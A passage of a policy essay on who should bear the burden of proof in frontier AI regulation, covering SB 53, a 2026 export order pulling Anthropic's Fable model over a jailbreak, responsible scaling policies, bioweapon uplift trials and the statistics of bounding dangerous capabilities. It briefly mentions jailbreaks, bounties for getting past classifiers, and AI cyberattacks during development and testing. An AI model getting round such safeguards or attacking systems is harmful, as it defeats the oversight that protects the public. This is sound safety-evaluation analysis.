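Both courts were interpreting statutes, and a legislature could write an AI law differently. An AI regulator would also have a harder task than OSHA or the EPA, which could study workers who had already died. A regulator can't wait for similar data on an AI-enabled pandemic, so a rule that required proof based on past harm would fail in the most serious cases.

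The US Constitution might limit a legislature's choice about who bears the burden of proof. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that if the First Amendment protects AI models as speech, courts would treat a licensing system as an administrative restraint on speech before publication. The government would then need clear standards, prompt decisions and court review, and it would have to justify each refusal. Courts would not require these safeguards if they found that the safety tests did not target the content of speech. Mark and Scher support approval systems, so they are not arguing on developers' behalf. Their analysis suggests a compromise in which developers have to apply for permission but officials have to prove their case for refusing it.

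### California's Senate Bill 53

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to disclose information about their models but not to get permission to release them. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new model. They have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

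This law gives officials no power to stop a model, however strong the evidence that it is dangerous. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but must prove that a developer failed to publish or report required information, broke its own framework, or made a false statement about catastrophic risk. A developer that honestly published an alarming assessment and followed its framework could release the model without violating the law. To block the release, the attorney general would have to prove a case in court under another law, such as public nuisance. In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

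*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, defends SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence. Acting too early may entrench bad policies, and acting too late may leave people exposed, so California trusts companies to design their own precautions and tries to verify what they report. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. According to the report, SB 53 should not be the final policy, and California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. For now, the law helps the state learn that a model is dangerous but gives it no way to act on that knowledge.

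### The June 2026 order and the withdrawal of two models

The federal government formally took the developers' side on June 2, 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order on AI. Some officials had wanted more oversight. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", according to an article in Just Security. Trump had pulled a draft of the order in May, hours before a signing ceremony. The draft had offered the government up to 90 days with a model before release, and the final version cut this to 30, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

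The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026) directed agencies to develop a classified method for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were advanced enough to be "covered frontier models". Their developers could voluntarily give the government early access. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The disclaimer applies only to that section, so it does not change the government's powers under other laws.

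About a week later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards for general use. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that on June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew the models for everyone.

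Commerce used a type of letter that tells a company it now needs a license to export something, effective immediately and without public consultation. Bloomberg published the letter's text on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, but restricted foreigners from all countries and did not explain which military uses the models enabled. The article also doubts that answering a user's prompt counts as exporting the model. A company argued in a lawsuit on June 23 that it does not.

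About two weeks after the order, Commerce dropped the Mythos license requirement for a list of organizations and for Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored the models on July 1.

Other developers adjusted quickly. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the program is now voluntary "in name only". The administration reportedly finished the program's rules in early August and declined to publish them.

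### The evidence and the missing standard

The evidence against Fable was a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, found by an outside company. The company was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the government's side, saying that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

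Independent critics mostly found the evidence weak. The security expert Katie Moussouris, whom Willison also quotes, thinks the supposed jailbreak largely consisted of asking the model to repair flawed code, which is ordinary work for a coding model. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that the government imposed no similar controls on GPT-5.5, even though the technique worked on it too. Neither point shows that Fable was safe. If both models share a dangerous weakness, the government may have been wrong not to restrict GPT-5.5 as well.

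The dispute was over whether Fable's safeguards worked, but the government published no danger threshold, test or confidence level that would settle it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because there was no formal testing process or agreed threshold behind it. The order also reversed the burden of proof without any change in the law. Ten days after saying it would not require licensing, the government had made Anthropic wait for permission. The export control statute exempts such decisions from the usual court review of agency action, so Anthropic could not easily have demanded the kind of evidence the Supreme Court required from OSHA.

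A developer cannot prepare to meet a standard that the government has not stated. Ball writes that it was unclear whether the government wanted Anthropic to fix one flaw, fix every flaw, or apologize. Anthropic could have run many more tests without knowing which result would count. A developer in that position does better to ask officials privately what they will accept, as OpenAI seems to have done, than to spend money on better tests.

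The government also suffers, because it can't show that it acted in good faith. The Defense Department was already fighting Anthropic in court over its decision to label the company a supply chain risk, and Secretary Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Even if the security concern was genuine, the order looked like part of that quarrel. Without a standard, nobody can tell whether the government wrongly withdrew a harmless model on June 12 or wrongly let a dangerous one return, so the government learned little about its own errors. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that Commerce could have published the nature of the threat, the steps needed to end it, and whether other models were likely to have the same problem.

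The classified benchmark may supply a threshold for cyber capabilities, but a developer can't easily design tests around a number it isn't allowed to see. Secrecy is partly justified if attackers could learn what to look for from a published benchmark. The government could still disclose how confident it has to be and how a developer may appeal.

Supporters of this view can fairly cite June 2026 as an example of the arbitrary power they fear. But a presumption in favor of developers was already official policy, and it didn't protect Anthropic because no procedure enforced it. In an essay published days before the letter arrived, Amodei proposed letting the government block a model that third-party assessment found to present "unacceptable risks", with protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. His proposal would keep the burden of proof on the state and give it a lawful way to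 meet it.

### Proving danger in a system the state cannot inspect

Developers hold the models, the test records and most of the expertise, so a regulator who has to prove danger may lack the evidence to do so. Waiting until release can also be too late to prevent harm. MacCarthy and Beier note in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (2026) that the cyberattacks by AI systems in the summer of 2026 happened during development and testing, before the public had access to the models.

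For decades, the burden of proof made it hard for U.S. regulators to get chemicals tested. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the EPA usually needed some evidence that a chemical might be dangerous or that people were widely exposed to it before it could order a company to run tests. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when its reviews began.

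Defenders of this view usually reply that the state can have strong powers to obtain evidence and still carry the burden of proof. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain AI development in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. Whether this is enough depends on which powers the state has.

Regulators can subpoena a company's documents, but they can't get the results of a test that nobody ran, and requiring them to prove danger gives developers little reason to run tests that might reveal it. Subpoenas are also slow, especially if the company contests them, and a model may be at the frontier for only a few months.

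Mandatory reporting works faster, but it depends on the company recognizing what it has seen and tends to reveal a danger only after something has gone wrong. There may also be too many incidents for a small state office to examine. MacCarthy and Beier cite a report that companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their AI experiments had gone wrong.

A right to test the model directly is much more useful, provided that the testing is thorough. The earlier test of 30 attempts would usually miss a model whose success rate was 10%, twice the threshold of 5%. With 200 attempts, a regulator would need 16 successes to prove at 95% confidence that a model was above the threshold, and a model with a 10% success rate would reach that number about 86% of the time. But the regulator needs people who can get the model to perform at its true rate. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing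 the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is generally skeptical of new AI regulation but supports giving independent evaluators meaningful access, partly because government agencies will struggle to hire enough experts.

The regulator also needs time before the release. American merger law offers a precedent. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, and officials can extend the wait by asking for more documents. To block the merger, the government still has to go to court and prove its case. A similar rule for AI would not require developers to prove that their models were safe. It would delay every covered model a little, and Ball's argument about short sales windows is a reason against such a delay.

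Such a rule would also have to deal with a developer that withheld records or gave inspectors a weakened version of its model. Courts sometimes let a jury assume that evidence a party destroyed would have hurt that party's case. An AI regulator could have a similar power to presume a model dangerous if its developer obstructed testing. This would shift part of the burden of proof to the developer, which would have to rebut the presumption.

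## The view that the burden should shift as the evidence of danger grows

On this view, a developer may go ahead with a model that looks harmless, but must prove that the model is safe once there is some evidence of danger. The burden usually shifts based on cheap early-warning tests of dangerous capabilities. If a model does badly on these tests, the developer can treat it as below the danger threshold with little further work. If it does well, the developer must show through more thorough testing that it is still below the threshold, or else treat it as above. AI companies have mostly adopted some version of this view, often under the name "if-then commitments".

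### How a warning test moves the burden

Suppose again that the threshold is a true success rate of 5%. The warning test consists of 30 attempts, and a single success triggers the warning. A nearly harmless model with a success rate of 0.1% passes about 97% of the time, although it could never pass a test this short if its developer had to prove safety. A model with a success rate of 10%, which would usually pass if regulators had to prove danger, triggers the warning about 96% of the time.

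When a model triggers the warning, its developer runs 200 more attempts. Four or fewer successes show with 95% confidence that the model's success rate is below the 5% threshold, and 16 or more show that it is above. A count from 5 to 15 shows neither, so the verdict is "not ruled out". Even a model with a true rate of 2% would receive this verdict from the longer test about 37% of the time.

If the only verdicts are pass and fail, an inconclusive result has to count as one or the other. A third verdict, "not ruled out", can instead lead to stronger filters on the model's answers, tighter security against theft, access for vetted users only, or more testing. These measures sacrifice far less than a refusal if the model is harmless, and prevent some of the damage if it isn't.

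The warning test is the weak point. In this example, the longer test would almost never clear a model with a 10% success rate, so nearly all false passes for such models come from the 4% that never trigger the warning. A model exactly at the threshold would pass about 21% of the time. Developers therefore try to make warning tests easier than the dangerous task, so that a model triggers the warning well before it becomes dangerous.

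### The sixfold buffer of 2023

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was built around such early warnings. It defined "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), sets of safeguards loosely modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories. Anthropic placed its models at the time at ASL-2. It reserved ASL-3 for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help.

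Anthropic fixed some pass marks in advance, such as 50% on a list of tasks for measuring autonomy. It planned to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", the computing power a model would have needed to reach its performance if training methods had not improved. The tests were meant to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model became dangerous. If a model fell just short of triggering the warning, its effective compute could quadruple before the next test and would still have to grow by a factor of 1.5 to reach the danger threshold.

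If a model tripped a test before the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, Anthropic would write new tests and update the policy before continuing. If the model was close to the threshold, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already crossed it, Anthropic would lock down its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

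This rule was strict, because it required training to stop when there was doubt. But it relied on a buffer that nobody knew how to measure, and Anthropic acknowledged in the same document that it was not possible to truly set an upper bound on a model's abilities.

### The affirmative case of 2024

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the fixed tests with a two-stage assessment. It would first check whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested thoroughly. This meant a fourfold increase in effective compute on relevant tests, or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. If neither applied, the model needed no further testing. The burden therefore shifted when a model had changed enough, even without evidence that it was dangerous.

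Anthropic then had to make an affirmative case that the model was unlikely to reach any threshold without surprising advances in widely available ways of improving it. The case had four parts:

- a map of the most likely and most serious routes to harm
- tests giving strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills
- a demonstration that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not draw those skills out
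- informal forecasts of how much results would improve before the next full assessment

If the case failed, Anthropic would "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold. According to a footnote, this might go on for a long time with models that Anthropic could neither show to be close to a threshold nor clear. The company would apply the ASL-3 safeguards, or temporary substitutes such as blocking some of the model's responses. If no substitute was good enough, it would withdraw the model, and it would not train anything as capable until its security was ready.

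Anthropic gives its reasons in the changelog of version 3.4 (July 2026). Tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or be too strict, and the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. Testing every three months had made teams put frequency ahead of quality. Anthropic also dropped the sixfold figure because the science of evaluation could not support a precise buffer.

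These are good reasons, but the change had a drawback. A pass mark fixed in advance constrains a company that wants to release its model. Under the 2024 policy, the chief executive and the company's responsible scaling officer saw the results before deciding whether the case was good enough.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a released model in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. The company had cleared the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, for release under ASL-2, but that model had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic therefore began preparing stronger safeguards before it knew whether the next model would need them.

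The most direct evidence came from an uplift trial in which Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, and average scores were 25% for the control group, 42% for the group with Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% for the group with the more capable Opus 4. Anthropic divided each model group's average by the control group's. It judged that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk.

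In another test, AI agents worked through long virology tasks that combined genetic design with laboratory protocols. A score below 50% would rule out the need for ASL-3, a score above 80% would count as evidence that the model needed it, and a score in between would call for more evaluation.

| Test | Anthropic's limits | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | up to 2.8 acceptable, 5 or more significant risk | 2.53 | 1.70 |
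| Virology task 1 | below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Virology task 2 | below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons knowledge | beats experts on 27 of 33 questions | 17 | 17 |
| Evading DNA screening | a workable design that evades screening | none | none |

Opus 4 technically passed the uplift trial, since its ratio of 2.53 was below the threshold of 2.8. Anthropic considered the result too close to the threshold to rule out ASL-3, which seems right for such small groups. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been above 2.8.

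The trial was also flawed because it could clear a model or leave the question open, but could hardly have shown that a model was dangerous. The control group averaged 25%, so even if everyone using Opus 4 had written a perfect plan, the ratio would have been only 4, below the limit of 5. Anthropic's alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also unreachable if it meant the difference between the two averages.

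Deloitte's biosecurity staff also questioned the models over three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of acquiring a weapon. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. But both models still made errors that would have stopped many attackers, and every participant in the uplift trial made a critical mistake. Opus 4 also did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7 on the weapons knowledge questions.

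Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 without deciding whether it had crossed the threshold. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not certain the model posed a severe risk but had not ruled it out. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes classifiers, separate AI models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of biological information. The company also paid outsiders to report ways around the classifiers and exempted some vetted organizations from certain blocks. It protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. It reserved the right to remove the new protections if further study showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

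Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 for release under ASL-2, even though both of its virology scores fell in the middle zone. The company relied on the lower uplift and on Deloitte's finding that the model performed much like Sonnet 3.7. The decision may well have been right, but it shows that a score in that zone had no fixed consequence. Anthropic judged the evidence as a whole and applied stronger safeguards to only one of the two models.

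Anthropic could also change the safeguards themselves. Eight days before the release, it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It argued that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the model's safeguards, and that few employees would be capable of stealing the model. The argument is plausible, but a promise to treat a model as above the threshold is weaker when the company can change what that treatment involves.

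The policy also required Anthropic to rule out the next level, ASL-4, which concerned substantial help to moderately resourced state weapons programs. Opus 4 did about as well as Sonnet 3.7 on short computational biology tasks and couldn't complete them consistently, even with specialist tools. Expert testers thought Opus 4 was unlikely to help other experts much with novel weapons. Anthropic did not treat the results from a set of creative biology questions as strong evidence because the set had no clear pass mark. The question designers expected human experts to score about 10%, which Sonnet 3.7 had apparently already exceeded.

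Anthropic was probably right that Opus 4 was far from ASL-4, but this conclusion rested mostly on expert judgment and on the model's resemblance to its predecessor. That comparison becomes risky if a company repeats it for every model, because a series of small improvements can add up to crossing the threshold.

### OpenAI's "High" models and Shanghai's colored zones

OpenAI makes similar precautionary decisions about biology. In July 2025 it began treating ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological capability, the level at which its framework requires safeguards before release, although it lacked definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) likewise reports "treating" a coding model as High in biology and applying the safeguards used for GPT-5. The evidence was mixed. The model scored 77% on questions about hands-on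 laboratory knowledge, against an expert consensus score of 80%. It beat the median expert at diagnosing problems in virology experiments but fell short at correcting errors in published laboratory protocols.

OpenAI handled cyberattacks differently in the same document. It tested the model on hacking competitions, known weaknesses in web applications and attacks against a simulated network. Excelling at all three was necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, because the exercises were easier than attacking a well-defended target. This is a sensible way to clear weak models, but it meant that doubt about a model that passed every test favored the developer, unlike in biology. By August 2026, as OpenAI's response to Astra showed, doubt counted against its models in cybersecurity too.

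*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, uses a "yellow line" to mark early warning signs and a "red line" to mark intolerable risk. Developers may release a model in the green zone as usual, with continuous monitoring. In the yellow zone, they must strengthen safeguards and control who can use the model. In the red zone, they must suspend development or release until they have reduced the risk.

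Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models from several companies and found none in the red zone. For biological and chemical risks, it could not rule out that most of them were in the yellow zone. This doubt is milder than Anthropic's about Opus 4 because it concerns whether the models had reached the warning line, not the danger threshold. If developers treated these models as yellow to be safe, they would need to control access to them. But anyone could download 13 of the 18, so their developers could no longer control who used them.

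### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic rewrote its policy again in February 2026. By then its models passed most of the biological tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity" and found that its uncertainty was a weak argument for getting other companies and governments to act. A similar problem affected its tests of how well models could do AI research, and it relied partly on a survey of its own staff to judge Claude Opus 4.6.

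Anthropic also feared that if it paused while less careful competitors continued, they would set the pace of development and it would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. It suspected that one company might be unable to build the safeguards for higher levels alone. It cited the research organization RAND, which considered protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

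Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Above each threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. For help with known biological weapons, for example, developers would have to show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Ideally, third parties would decide which arguments were adequate. Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections or better ones and to publish regular reports on its models' risks, but it does not promise to meet the industry standard on its own.

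Anthropic does commit to delaying development in two situations. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will wait until it can make the strong argument or no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make that argument, it will wait until it matches their precautions. In a close race that includes one careless company, neither condition applies. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has also been to strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it is not obliged to pause.

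Later versions mostly redefine the thresholds. In May 2026 Anthropic revised the threshold for novel biological weapons to fit the threat it had in mind more closely. In July it decided that a model would not cross the AI-research threshold by greatly speeding up research that would otherwise be slowing down, if the overall pace stayed the same, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of rapid self-improvement. Anthropic admitted that this threshold had been hard to put into practice.

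Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, worry that the company is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They point out that the old policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a threshold without equivalent protections. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have thought the company had bound itself more tightly than it had. On balance, Williams and Freund prefer an honest account of the company's limits to a promise it would not keep, and they accept Anthropic's point that the old rules discouraged it from declaring a threshold crossed.

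Their judgment of Anthropic's candor is fair. But the new policy drops much of what made the burden shift. In 2024, if Anthropic could not show that a model was below a threshold, it had to add safeguards or stop. Now, for dangers its existing safeguards don't cover, it has to explain why the benefits of going ahead justify the risk.

### When the only choices are to proceed or to stop

Shifting the burden works well when there is a useful fallback, as there was for Opus 4. Anthropic could add classifiers that, by its account, needed a moderate amount of extra computing power, and customers lost access to a narrow range of answers. If the model was harmless, adding the classifiers unnecessarily did little damage. Anthropic could decide that the safeguards were worth having in case Opus 4 was above the threshold, without knowing whether it was.

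Sometimes no fallback exists. If a developer publishes a model's weights, users can remove the safeguards. A company that fears theft by a leading intelligence agency may have no adequate defense. If training has been halted, a certifier has to decide whether a developer may build a larger model, and filters on the current model's answers don't make the next one safe to train.

In such cases, the rule must either stop the developer or let it proceed when danger is "not ruled out". If the rule stops the developer, a model with a 2% success rate would be held back 37% of the time after the longer test, even though it is well below the 5% threshold. If the rule lets the developer proceed, a model with an 8% rate would get through about 46% of the time. Once a model has tripped the warning, the rule therefore becomes one of the other two views, and its supporters have to choose which. Anthropic's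 2023 policy required the company to stop, and its 2026 policy allows it to proceed in a close race.

Smaller steps can put off this choice. In 2024 Anthropic allowed its responsible scaling officer to restrict further training to less than a fourfold increase if a model was barely below a threshold. A certifier could similarly permit a modest increase after a halt and then require new tests. This limits how far a developer can overshoot only if the tests can detect the danger before the next step. If each round of tests is inconclusive, a series of small approved increases can produce a large model that the certifier would have refused to approve all at once.

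Warning tests would still be useful after a halt, because they could clear small and weak models with little effort and leave inspectors more time for the rest. They would be less useful for the largest models. As models improve, nearly every new frontier model sets off the older warnings, so its developer has the burden of proof from the start. A rule for ending a halt would need to state in advance what happens if that developer's evidence is inconclusive. Otherwise, officials will have to decide when the results arrive, while the developer waits to start training.

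## How many clean tests it takes to bound a dangerous ability

Whichever side has the burden of proof, someone has to decide how long a test should be. Suppose a model's true success rate on a dangerous task is p, and testers let it try n times. If the attempts are independent, the chance of a clean result, in which the model fails every time, is

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

A model with a true success rate of 1% has about a 37% chance of making 100 attempts without a success, so 100 clean attempts are weak evidence that a model's rate is below 1%. At 299 attempts, that chance drops just below 5%, and it is even lower for models with higher rates. A certifier who requires 299 clean attempts will therefore pass a model at or above the 1% threshold less than 5% of the time.

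To find the upper confidence bound for a clean result, set this chance equal to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is close to 3/n unless the test is very short. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces it to a 1983 medical article titled "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" For 520 clean trials, the exact bound is about 0.57%, or 1 in 174, and the rule of three gives 0.58%.

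| Threshold | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more trials, but dividing the threshold by ten takes ten times as many.

The choice of threshold therefore matters more than the choice of confidence level, and a danger threshold written in words doesn't specify a number. If the concern is that a model could reliably help novices, a success rate of several percent may be the right threshold, and a few dozen attempts are enough. If a single success could be catastrophic and many people will try, even 0.01% is high, because ten thousand attempts at that rate have about a 63% chance of producing at least one success.

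Uplift trials are also far more expensive than automated tests because they take up people's time, whereas a computer can run thousands of prompts overnight. Every participant in Anthropic's uplift trial of Claude Opus 4 made a critical mistake, but each group had only 8 to 10 people, which limits how reassuring the result is. If all the people in a group make such a mistake, the upper bound on the share of similar people who would avoid one is 26% for a group of ten and 31% for a group of eight.

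A clean result, however long the test, can justify the claim that the rate is below some small number, but not that it is zero. Chang (2026) makes this point formally in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*. The usual textbook error bars hide this uncertainty because they shrink to zero width when there are no successes. They rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which needs plenty of data. Bowyer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals with Fewer than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, found that such error bars are usually much too narrow in small evaluations. The exact formula above doesn't have this problem.

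### The price in false failures

A test that allows no successes often fails models whose true success rate is below the threshold. With 299 trials and a 1% threshold, a model with a true rate of 0.5% passes only about 22% of the time. More generally, a model whose rate is a fraction f of the threshold passes with a probability of about 0.05<sup>f</sup>, whatever the threshold is. A model at a tenth of the threshold passes about 74% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a model's rate must be about 1/58 of the threshold.

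A test's power is its chance of rejecting a false null hypothesis. When the developer must prove safety, power is the chance that a harmless model passes. The certifier can raise power by running more trials and allowing a few successes. Each test in this table passes a model at the 1% threshold at most 5% of the time.

| Successes allowed | Trials | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% |
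|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% | over 99% |
| 12 | 1,941 | 82% | over 99% |

The longer tests are no better at stopping a model that is exactly at the threshold. They mainly make a harmless model less likely to fail by chance. A developer that is sure its model is far below the threshold can save money by choosing a short test.

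Models close to the threshold need impractically long tests to pass reliably. A model with a true rate of 0.8% would need roughly 14,000 trials to pass four times out of five, and the number grows without limit as the rate approaches 1%. So a gate of this kind always has a safety margin in practice, even if the rule doesn't mention one. A developer that wants to pass must build a model well below the threshold, and the shorter the test, the further below it the model must be.

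### Stopping early and starting again

The certifier has to choose a row of the table before testing starts. Suppose a developer runs 299 trials, sees one success and extends the test to 473 trials, where one success is allowed. If a second success appears, it extends the test again, to 628. Each test alone would pass a model at the threshold at most 5% of the time, but the three together would pass it about 9.3% of the time. More extensions would raise that figure further.

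A tester who wants to look at the results before testing ends needs a method that allows for it. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The tester tracks the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if the model is dangerous, divided by their probability if it is not. The test ends when this ratio is low enough to certify the model or high enough to refuse certification.

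For example, suppose a dangerous model succeeds in 1% of trials and a harmless one in 0.1%. Each failed attempt multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991, and each success multiplies it by 10. If the tester certifies the model when the ratio falls to 1/20 and refuses when it reaches 20, both error rates stay at or below 5%. A model that never succeeds passes after 332 trials, and each success adds about 254 more. The tester refuses certification if the model succeeds twice within roughly the first 180 trials.

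This test would take about 420 trials on average for a model with a true rate of 0.1%. That is about a third fewer than the 628 trials in the most similar fixed test, which allows two successes. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40% when the model lacks the ability. The savings matter if each trial takes an expert an afternoon, but they don't change how the number of trials grows as the threshold falls.

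Wald's test compares two chosen rates, and a model whose rate lies between them may get either verdict. Chang recommends confidence sequences for broader claims. These are bounds that hold simultaneously at every point in the test, so a tester can stop whenever the upper bound falls below the threshold. They are wider than the bounds from a fixed-length test because they allow the tester to stop at any point.

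### Testing several abilities

Developers usually test for several dangerous abilities. If a model must pass every test to be certified, the certifier can keep each test at 95% confidence, however many tests there are. A model that is above the threshold for any one ability has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that ability, and having to pass the other tests can only lower its chance of being certified.

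Separate claims about each ability do need a correction. Suppose a developer announces each ability that a model appears to lack, and the model is exactly at the threshold for all ten abilities tested. If the tests are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one announcement will be wrong. This matters if anyone acts on a single announcement, for example by removing the chemistry filters because the model passed the chemistry test.

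The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of claims. For ten claims, the error limit for each test falls from 5% to 0.5%, which raises the number of clean trials needed for a 1% threshold from 299 to 528. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a less strict correction based on Simes' method.

With the gate, by contrast, the chance of a false failure grows with each ability tested. A model whose success rate is a tenth of the threshold for all ten abilities has a 74% chance of passing each 299-trial test, but only about a 5% chance of passing all ten. With 628 trials per ability and two successes allowed, it would pass the gate about 77% of the time. Anyone who adds abilities to a gate should therefore lengthen each test in this way, or even models well below the thresholds will usually fail.

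If regulators have to prove danger, correcting for multiple tests makes a dangerous ability harder to detect, because it sets a stricter error limit. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a proposal for measuring how much models help people do harm, warns that strict corrections such as Bonferroni's can hide real risks. It recommends publishing both corrected and uncorrected results, and making studies large enough to detect the smallest worrying effect 95% of the time. It also objects to treating "no significant difference" as a finding of safety. Researchers who want to claim safety should show that the effect lies within limits they set beforehand, which puts the burden of proof back on them.

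A developer may also want to make claims about many settings, such as different languages or kinds of user. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, proved that if the settings have nothing in common, the number of queries needed to estimate a model's performance in all of them grows in proportion to the number of settings. If the settings overlap heavily, one set of queries can cover them all, and its size grows only with the logarithm of the number of settings.

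Wu and colleagues also studied claims that a model gets every case right. A model could concentrate all its errors in a small set of inputs that nobody tries. They proved that, for broad classes of models, a tester who can't see inside such a model can't distinguish it from a perfect one with any practical number of queries. The same reasoning applies to a claim that no prompt will bring out a dangerous ability, so counting failures can support a claim about a rate but not one about every possible prompt.

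### How existing test sets measure up

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi criticized several published evaluations of dangerous abilities as too small. Kaur examined eight public test sets, most of which check whether a model gives harmful answers. The same arithmetic applies to both kinds of test, but a refusal to answer is much weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability.

Seven of the eight sets have at least 299 prompts, enough for a clean result to bound the harm rate below 1% at 95% confidence. None is large enough to bound it below 0.1%, which takes 2,995 prompts, because the largest has 2,100. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would get a clean result about 59% of the time on AdvBench, a popular set of 520 harmful requests, and about 73% of the time on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts.

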